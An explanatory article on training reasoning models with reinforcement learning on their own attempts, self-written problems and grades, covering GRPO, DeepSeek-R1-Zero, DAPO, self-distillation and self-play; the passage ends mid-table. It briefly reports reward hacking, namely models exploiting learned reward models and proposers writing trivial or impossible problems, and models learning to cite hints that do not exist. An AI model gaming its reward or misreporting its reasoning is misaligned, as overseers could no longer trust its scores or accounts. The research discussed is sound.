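# Reinforcement learning on self-generated attempts, problems and grades in reasoning models, and its effect on AI progress

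## What it means for a model to improve by training on its own output

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Much of both models' skill at mathematics and programming came from training on their own answers.

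Developers make such a model in two stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. The second, post-training, covers all later training and is "a catch-all term" according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). Some post-training is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples. A growing part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task and receives a score, and an algorithm then changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies put most of their computing power into pre-training before 2024, and moved a growing share to post-training during that year.

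When a model trains on its own output in RL, the new information comes from the score, which separates the good answers from the bad. If the model imitated all of its answers without a score, there would be no reason to expect it to improve.

### One problem, from prompt to update

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described DeepSeek's method in detail. They print part of an attempt by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1, at this problem: for $a > 1$, find the sum of the real solutions of

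$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x.$$

The answer is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. Squaring twice gives $x^4-2ax^2-x+a^2-a=0$, which has four real roots, but only one solves the original equation. Adding all four would incorrectly give 0, because the polynomial has no $x^3$ term.

To use such a problem in RL, software first places the question in a template, a few sentences that instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model in its current state, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible answer. The software samples 16 attempts, or rollouts, from the policy. Sampling involves chance, so the attempts differ. Some might stop at 0, while others might test the four roots and reject three. A checker then compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.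 A score like this, which a program can compute, is called a verifiable reward. DeepSeek added a second reward for following the format.

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, not counting the format reward. An attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of -0.25. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), rescales the advantages and adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the correct attempts slightly more probable and the text of the wrong ones slightly less. The score doesn't indicate which line of algebra went wrong. The updated model then attempts other problems.

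Each update in DeepSeek's run used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts, the run raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

An environment is a task together with its tools, starting state and scoring rule. For the equation above, it is little more than a question and an answer key. DeepSeek's bug-fixing tasks needed a description of the fault, the faulty source code, and tests that the repaired program must pass. Earlier RL on chatbots mostly rewarded text that people preferred, which is partly a matter of taste. Mathematics and code suit RL better because their answers can be verified, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

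Good human solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that a model needs to learn, according to Guo and colleagues. An older reason for training a model on its own attempts is that a model that only copies good examples may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. Understanding AI illustrates this with the work of Stephane Ross, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University around 2009, who trained a network to copy his play in a kart-racing game. Ross drove well, so his recordings showed mostly the middle of the road. When the network drifted a little to one side, it was in a position that was rare in the recordings, so it made a worse mistake and soon left the track. Ross and his advisor, Drew Bagnell, proposed letting the network drive during training. A language model that trains on its own attempts has the same advantage, since those attempts contain its own mistakes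 and recoveries.

### What the model supplies and what comes from outside

Researchers use the term "self-improvement" even when a model depends on outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the learning loop run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on the one before. This definition allows for outside checkers, teacher models and reward models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run fits it, although many of the things the run relied on came from outside the model.

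The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of those pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from a competitor's systems as well as from people. They also credit the mathematics and code in this material with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions at all. The 26,000 mathematics questions used for RL came from exams and competitions, and each had a reference answer. People wrote the template and the scoring rules, and they also intervened during the run. At around update 8,200, DeepSeek's researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, a change the training loop could not have made on its own. Accuracy and response length both jumped afterward.

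Other methods hand over more of the work. They differ in what the model generates:

| What the model generates | Typical arrangement | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts only | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: the model answers a fixed set of questions | The base model's data, the questions, answer keys and tests, computing power, training settings |
| Attempts and problems | Self-play between a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which answers them | The base model's data, a checker such as a program that runs code, rules for a valid problem, computing power |
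| Attempts and grades | The model judges its own answers | The base model's data, usually the questions, the grading instructions, computing power |
| The training procedure | An AI agent writes training code, chooses data and runs experiments | The goal, the test that measures success, computing power, the decision to use the result |

A model can fit more than one row, and the rows are not successive stages. A model that writes its own problems but is graded by an independent checker gets more reliable feedback than one that grades itself on problems from people. A central point of *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, is that self-training works where something can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. The survey distinguishes bounded improvement, measured against a fixed external standard, from open-ended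 improvement, in which a system also changes the standard. Nearly all the work it covers is bounded.

### From backgammon to language

Self-play is much older than language models. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network rated every legal move for both sides and chose the one with the best expected outcome, and the results of the games were used to correct its estimates. It started with random weights, so it played badly at first, and its early games could last several thousand moves, compared with the usual 50 to 60 in games between people. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games. Later versions, which also received features of the position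 that Tesauro had designed by hand, were far stronger. One of them finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

The learning algorithm does not explain all of this success. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair obtained a competitive player from self-play with simple hill-climbing and no reinforcement learning method, which suggests that backgammon itself helps. Tesauro suspected that the dice were responsible, since they force players into a variety of positions and help bring every game to an end. He warned that in a game without dice, a program playing against itself might explore a narrow range of positions and develop "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

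DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, which are games without dice, by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind gave it only the rules of each game and added random noise to its choice of moves so that it would explore. Each game was scored under the rules as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusted the network to predict the actual results more closely and to prefer the moves that a look-ahead search had favoured. The updated network played the next games. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Those four hours took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games and only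 64 training the networks on them.

Games were the easy case, for reasons Tesauro had already set out. A computer can simulate a board with little computation and generate potentially unlimited experience. The rules also define success, so the score measures exactly what the program is meant to achieve. In self-play, the opponent also improves along with the learner, so the games do not become too easy.

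Little of this is available for language. Someone has to write or find the problems. A math checker usually checks only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong, and DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. A language model also can't start from random play, as AlphaZero did, because a random string of tokens would almost never solve the equation above. Every attempt would score 0, leaving nothing to reinforce. Pre-training on human text gets the process started.

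Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to written reasoning in *STaR* (2022). They trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on its own explanations that had led to the right answer, then repeated the procedure with the improved model. It reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times its size that had been trained to answer directly. Each question has five options, so a blind guess is right one time in five. A right answer is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning, and the method relies on the assumption that explanations leading to right answers are better than the others.

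Two years later OpenAI applied RL to written reasoning on a large scale. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training. Accuracy rose with more computing power for RL and with more time to reason on each question. OpenAI did not disclose the training tasks or the rewards, so outsiders could not repeat the work. DeepSeek's paper gave them a method, though not necessarily OpenAI's. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one AI researcher said R1 had been "quite influential".

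### Three loops

People who speak of AI improving itself may mean any of three processes, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

In the within-run loop, a better policy produces better attempts, which train it further during the same training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, went through 10,400 updates in one run.

In the successor loop, one model's outputs, grades or environments become training material for the next model. DeepSeek also did this when training R1. For the first stage, Guo and colleagues collected thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, and kept the readable attempts with correct answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote these more cleanly, and human annotators supplied examples of the style and verified the rewritten text. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated test cases for coding problems, and the researchers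 kept the tests that accepted known correct solutions and rejected known faulty ones. A later round of imitation used about 800,000 examples, including selected outputs of a partly trained R1, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

The research loop, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, is the broadest of the three. Chen and colleagues cite a claim by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. They use the claim to frame their survey but decline to treat it as evidence.

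A gain in one loop need not carry over to another, as DeepSeek's results show. The within-run loop raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 percentage points, to 77.9%. The first intermediate version of R1, after imitating the tidied-up attempts, scored only 59.0%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of that dataset. Further rounds of RL and imitation brought the finished R1 to 79.8%, less than two points above R1-Zero. The improvement was much larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, where R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%, but R1's training also included general instructions and rewards for preferred answers.

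These scores are even less informative about how quickly the next model will arrive, which depends on how long experiments take, how many chips are available, and whether anybody has a good idea of what to try. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Anthropic regards choosing which problems matter as the remaining bottleneck. The 80% share of merged code measures who writes the code, and the time saved on a new model could be a much smaller percentage. AI can also contribute to AI development without any model training on its own output. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, has found some that improve the infrastructure used to develop AI, which can make training cheaper whatever data a model learns from. Likewise, a training run that has stopped improving does not prove that AI research has slowed down.

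## How a model learns from its own graded attempts

The simplest way to train a model on its own graded attempts is to throw away the wrong ones and have the model imitate the rest. Researchers call this rejection sampling. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues applied to GPT-J in 2022, is an early example.

The researchers started with questions whose answers they knew and about ten worked examples in the style they wanted. Using the examples as a guide, GPT-J wrote an explanation and an answer for every question. The researchers kept the explanations that ended in the right answer and trained GPT-J further on them, a step called fine-tuning. The improved model then wrote new explanations and answers for the same questions. To avoid overfitting, each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original GPT-J, so improvements carried over between rounds only through the collected explanations.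 The researchers stopped when accuracy levelled off.

A question that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the collection, so improvement ends once the model stops solving new questions. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer as a hint, asked for an explanation that leads to it, and deleted the hint from the training example, a method they called rationalization. On the CommonsenseQA test, it raised the share of training questions in use from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy barely changed, from 10.1% to 10.7%. The researchers also tried drawing more varied attempts instead of giving hints, but this produced more right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

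### The policy gradient

Rejection sampling discards wrong attempts. A policy gradient method calculates how to change the model's parameters to raise its average score, and it can learn from wrong attempts as well as correct ones.

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces attempt $y$ at problem $x$, and $R(y)$ for the score. The average score is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(y)$. Nobody can add up this sum, because there are far too many possible attempts. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

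$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over attempts drawn from the policy, so a few samples give an estimate of it. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the probability of attempt $y$, and the score determines how far to move in that direction. The checker can be any program, since the formula uses only its output.

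If correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the wrong ones drop out of the formula. STaR filters attempts in the same way, and Zelikman and colleagues describe their method as an approximation to the policy gradient. It differs from the formula by using roughly the model's most likely answer to each question instead of random samples, and by taking many training steps on the same batch.

Most methods also subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from $R(y)$. This doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all attempts must add up to 1, but it makes the estimate less noisy. It also gives wrong attempts a negative weight. If 15 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has a weight of 0.06 and the wrong one has a weight of -0.94.

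The log probability of an attempt is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Training on a correct attempt therefore reinforces every token equally, including those in mistakes the model later corrected. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in correct ones.

### GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for language models before GRPO, estimates the baseline with a second neural network called a critic, which is typically as large as the policy. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and saved the cost of the critic by comparing attempts at the same problem with one another. For a group of $G$ attempts with scores $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

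$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. Other results for a group of eight are as follows:

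| Correct attempts | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | -0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | -2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

With GRPO, a model learns only from problems it solves some of the time. If all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

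*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. A problem solved once in eight attempts would carry 44% of the total weight of one solved four times without the division, and 66% with it.

The full objective adds two safeguards. Token $t$ of attempt $i$ contributes the term

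$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and training maximises the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy gives to token $t$, divided by the probability under the policy that wrote the attempt. The two policies differ because generating attempts is slow and developers use each batch for several updates. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of DeepSeek's paper that appeared in *Nature*, report generating 8,192 attempts at a time and splitting them among 16 updates.

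Clipping limits how far the policy can move on one batch. With the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$, training stops raising the probability of a token in a correct attempt once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a wrong attempt once it has fallen by 20%. In the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek used $\varepsilon=10$, which lets a probability grow elevenfold and places no limit on its fall. Guo and colleagues explain that a low value stops learning on many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

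The other safeguard is an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are the same. In the gradient given in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty adds $\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ to each token's advantage. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 for R1-Zero. If the policy has made a token twice as likely as it was under the reference, the penalty subtracts 0.0005, which is tiny compared with an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 updates, so the penalty did not keep R1-Zero close to its starting model for long.

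### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is notable in the field's history for what DeepSeek left out of its training. DeepSeek skipped the usual step of having a base model imitate worked examples before RL, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model would try. For the same reason, the template gave no advice on how to reason. The researchers scored answers with fixed rules instead of neural networks that predict whether an answer is good, because they had found that a model learns to exploit such networks during a long RL run.

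Over the training run, the model's attempts grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it checked its work and backtracked more often. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, which the researchers called an "aha moment".

DeepSeek has published two different final scores for R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gives 71.0%, and the *Nature* version, from September 2025, gives 77.9%. Neither main text explains the change. Both versions give 86.7% when the model answers each problem many times and the most common answer counts, and their scores on MATH-500 and two programming tests are also identical. The gain over the initial 15.6% is at least 55 percentage points with either score, but the choice of score can change how R1-Zero compares with other models. OpenAI's o1, at 74%, is ahead of R1-Zero if the first score is used and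 behind it if the second is used.

Others found the result hard to repeat. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports that plain GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to only 30% on the same test. DeepSeek had reached 47% with that model. The researchers suspected DeepSeek's paper had left out important details.

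### Why the loop runs, and why it slows

Updates on problems of middling difficulty also improve the model on harder ones, which makes the process a loop. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a correct one, so the model usually learns nothing from that problem. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 10%, the chance rises to 81%, and the model starts to learn from the problem regularly.

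In STaR's arithmetic experiments, learning to add shorter numbers prepared GPT-J to add longer ones. Without hints, it generally did poorly at adding numbers of a given length until it had become good at adding numbers one digit shorter.

The same arithmetic also slows the loop down. Problems that the model always solves stop contributing to the updates. During ByteDance's run, the share of problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts kept growing, so each batch contained fewer useful problems and the updates became noisier. Problems far beyond the model's ability don't help either, because they never produce a correct attempt to reinforce. As training goes on, a fixed set of problems splits into those that are too easy and those that are too hard.

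The policy also loses variety. Researchers measure variety by entropy, $H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of next token $v$. Entropy is 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. In ByteDance's first experiments entropy fell quickly, which is usually called entropy collapse, and some groups of attempts came out nearly identical. Identical attempts get identical scores, so losing variety also removes the score differences that GRPO learns from.

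Rewarding successful attempts tends to cause entropy collapse, in which the model's attempts become less varied. Suppose the policy uses one correct method in 60% of attempts and another in 20%, and fails in the rest. Both methods have the same advantage, but the first is reinforced three times as often because it appears three times as often. Its lead therefore grows, even though it is no better than the second. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds, both in theory and in experiments, that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the collapse, and proposes adjusting their weight during training. It also links a deeper collapse to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

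### DAPO and other repairs

Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, delays the collapse but does not prevent it, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

ByteDance's researchers traced part of the problem to clipping. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch. The limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restrains the growth of rare tokens but not common ones. Their remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit from 20% to 28% and keeps the lower one at 20%. A token that started at 0.01 and hit the upper limit in ten consecutive batches would reach 0.062 under the old rule and 0.118 under the new one.

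Another part of DAPO, dynamic sampling, discards problems that give no training signal because the model's attempts are all right or all wrong. The software draws extra problems to replace them until the batch is full. This requires more attempts, but ByteDance's researchers report that training reached the same accuracy sooner.

DAPO also treats long attempts differently. GRPO averages within each attempt first, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than one in a short attempt, while DAPO gives every token equal weight. Attempts that reached the length limit had been penalized as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. The researchers first left these attempts out of the update, then later added a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit. Unlike DeepSeek, they dropped the KL penalty, since a reasoning model has to move a long way from its base model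 anyway.

Adding the changes one at a time gave these scores on the 2024 AIME:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving out attempts cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% |

The full method passed DeepSeek's 47% in half as many updates. Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, eight points, but each change was added to the earlier ones, and the gains might have been different in another order. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so eight points equal two to three problems, although averaging over 32 runs of the test removes some of the luck.

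DAPO's fixes are not always enough. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of RL on one or a few graphics processors, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at update 30. Entropy exploded in two later versions, and Clip-Higher alone did not stabilise the version after those.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling has a more basic limitation, which is that it discards hard problems. Training then concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, which may hold the model back where it most needs to improve. The paper instead proposes varying the number of attempts with the problem. For a problem solved 1% of the time, going from 16 attempts to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to 47%. But if the success rate is practically zero, more sampling won't help, and the model needs some other source of information.

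### Self-distillation with extra information

Many hard problems come with a reference solution, and failed programs produce error messages. Grading against an answer key reduces this information to a single score. Self-distillation uses more of it by running the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the problem and the extra information, while the student receives only the problem. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's. Researchers call the extra information privileged because the model will not have it when deployed. STaR's rationalization was an early related method that used the answer as a hint.

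In the most common form, the student writes an attempt $y$ of $T$ tokens, and the teacher, with access to reference solution $r$, gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. As *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) sets it out, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,r,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

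where $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to that point and $\bar\theta$ is a copy of the parameters that the update leaves alone. Suppose the student has found the four roots of the equation in the previous section and is about to add them up. A teacher with the solution in view might give a high probability to testing each root first, and training would shift the student in that direction.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives three reasons for the method's popularity: it provides feedback on every token, whereas RL provides one score per attempt; it requires no stronger model; and it corrects the student in situations that the student's own attempts lead to. The student can also learn from a problem when all its attempts fail, because the loss doesn't depend on a correct answer.

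But a teacher who knows the answer may take steps that make no sense without it. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried to filter these steps out. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, with RL until it stopped improving, then collected 197 problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. When they doubled the number of attempts to 128, the model solved only one of them.

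For each problem, the model compared a failed attempt with the reference solution and wrote a hint that identified the error and a way forward without revealing the answer. Software then found the ten places in the attempt where the hint would most change the next token, picked one, and deleted everything after it. The model continued from there with the hint in view, but it could choose only tokens it would have given a probability above 2% without the hint. If the new attempt failed, the process began again with a new hint, for up to four rounds. With at most 64 continuations per problem, as many as in the original attempts, the model solved 147 of the 197 problems (74.6%).

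The 2% rule cut the share of problems the model solved in a single round of 16 continuations from 92.9% to 32.0%. But it also cut, from an average of 25 per attempt to 0.02, the number of phrases that gave away the use of a hint. A model that trains on attempts containing such phrases can learn to refer to hints that don't exist.

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the recovered attempts and resumed RL. Its average accuracy on three recent mathematics competitions reached 66.8%, compared with 61.9% when RL continued without the fine-tuning. For a smaller model with four billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 57.4% and 52.2%. Training the larger model to imitate attempts written with the full solution in view covered all 197 problems, but its accuracy reached only 62.0%, so having solutions the model could reproduce mattered more than covering more problems.

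These gains come with caveats. Each figure is the score of a method's best checkpoint, chosen using the same competitions, which inflates the results for every method. The researchers' own RL before the plateau lasted only about 100 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, although Qwen3-8B had already had extensive post-training. The share of problems that the larger model solved at least once in eight tries rose only from 78.9% to 80.1%, which bears on the dispute over whether RL adds new abilities.

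*Self-Distilled Reasoner*, by Zhao and colleagues (2026), proposed the token-by-token method in the formula above. When Wu and colleagues ran it from the same starting points, the larger model peaked at 64.1%, which was 2.2 points above continued RL. It then declined quickly. The smaller model gained 0.8 points. These measurements come from a competitor, and Zhao and colleagues might have tuned the method better.

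Other research gives reasons to expect such a decline. A teacher model that has the solution has little reason to hesitate or check its work, and one research group cited in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) attributes the damage to students that stop expressing uncertainty. In R1-Zero, more checking had accompanied higher scores. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports that the same information can harm models that reason at length and help those trained mainly to follow instructions. It ranks a full worked solution among the riskier kinds of information because the student may memorise it.

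It is also unclear how much the extra information contributes. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* cites an experiment in which the gains remained competitive after the reference solution was replaced with a different problem and its solution. If an irrelevant solution works about as well, the student must be learning something more general from the teacher, such as a style of reasoning, which would help little with a problem the model can't solve. Wu and colleagues' method is less open to this objection because it trains only on attempts that a checker has confirmed.

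## Models that write their own practice problems

A model learns less from a fixed set of training problems as it improves. One response is to have the model write new problems as a proposer and answer them as a solver. The proposer and solver can be the same model or separate copies of it. Ideally, the problems get harder as the solver gets better, much as TD-Gammon's opponent got stronger when it played against itself.

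A newly written problem comes with no answer key, so much depends on where the answers come from. In backgammon, by contrast, the rules determine who won.

### From a proposed problem to an update

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave both roles to a single model and used the programming language Python to produce the answer keys. Each training step begins with the model as proposer. It reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, with a short program and an input. For example, the program might sort a list and return the second number, and the input might be the list 9, 3, 5.

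Software then runs the program to check that the problem is valid. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing or use packages that could harm the system. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the two outputs differ, because a program with random results has no single right answer. The example returns 5, which becomes the answer key.

Next, the model attempts the problem as solver. Problems come in three forms:

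- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any list whose second-smallest number is 5 would count.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on examples it has not seen.

Python scores a correct answer 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. The proposer's score depends on how often the solver succeeded. A single update then changes the model in both roles. The algorithm is similar to GRPO, but it compares each score with the average for the same role and form of problem, instead of with other attempts at the same problem.

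Zhao and colleagues gave the model only one example problem, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did without Python as well. It trained two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer to a question becomes the answer key. Software keeps the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the key, and the solver trains on those with GRPO.

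### Rewarding the right difficulty

A proposer that earned points whenever the solver failed could simply write impossible problems, and one that earned points for the solver's successes could write trivial ones. Both methods therefore give nothing at the extremes. If $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct, Absolute Zero's proposer earns

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

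R-Zero's proposer earns $r=1-2\left|a-\tfrac12\right|$, where $a$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. Before that penalty, the two formulas give:

| Success rate (Absolute Zero) or agreement rate (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver can only just solve, although they say it favours moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts would earn the proposer 0.875. This makes the reward noisy for hard problems. If the solver has a 5% chance of success on each of eight attempts, the proposer has a 66% chance of earning nothing and will usually earn 0.875 otherwise. R-Zero's reward peaks when half of the solver's answers match the key.

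The more important difference is that R-Zero measures agreement rather than correctness. If five of the ten answers share the same mistake and the others are scattered, the proposer earns the full reward and the wrong answer becomes the answer key. If all ten share the mistake, the proposer earns nothing and the software discards the question. The agreement rate can't be zero, because the most common answer always agrees with itself. A question that draws ten different answers has an agreement rate of 0.1 and still earns a reward of 0.2.

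### Proofs and saved states as answer keys

Running a Python program shows what it does, but tests on a few inputs can miss errors on others. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used formal verification instead in *Propose, Solve, Verify*. Their proposer writes a specification, which states mathematically what inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust and a proof. A checker called Verus accepts the pair only if the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

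Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it cannot complete the proof. GRPO would then make that program less likely, so Wilf and colleagues trained the solver to imitate only accepted programs, much as STaR did. They did not train the proposer, so it could not learn to exploit a reward. Its prompt contained earlier problems, labelled from easy to impossible according to the solver's latest results, and asked for a new one at a given difficulty. The proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification was worth solving.

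In tasks with many steps, such as organising payments across several phone apps, the proposer often can't tell from the starting screen what is possible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores the environment, chooses a task and carries it out. Software saves the final state and the states after any subtasks the proposer marks along the way. It then resets the environment and gives the solver only the task description. The solver scores 1 if it ends in the saved final state, and otherwise scores the share of subtasks it completed.

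The proposer's difficulty reward has the same shape as R-Zero's, but it is based on the solver's success at reaching the saved state instead of agreement among answers. The proposer also earns a bonus for each distinct subtask and for using a variety of actions.

Partial credit lets GRPO learn even when every attempt fails. If eight failed attempts were each equally likely to complete one subtask or none, the chance that all eight scored the same would be $2\times0.5^8$, or about 0.8%. By the end of training on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, about 22% of the solver's attempts scored zero with subtasks, compared with 39% without them.

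### What the methods achieved

The table gives one main result for each method. The tests differ, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Method and starting model | What supplies the key | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Python | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 with RL on 57,000 curated problems |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | The solver's most common answer | 42.6 | 49.1 | 45.0 with questions from an untrained proposer |
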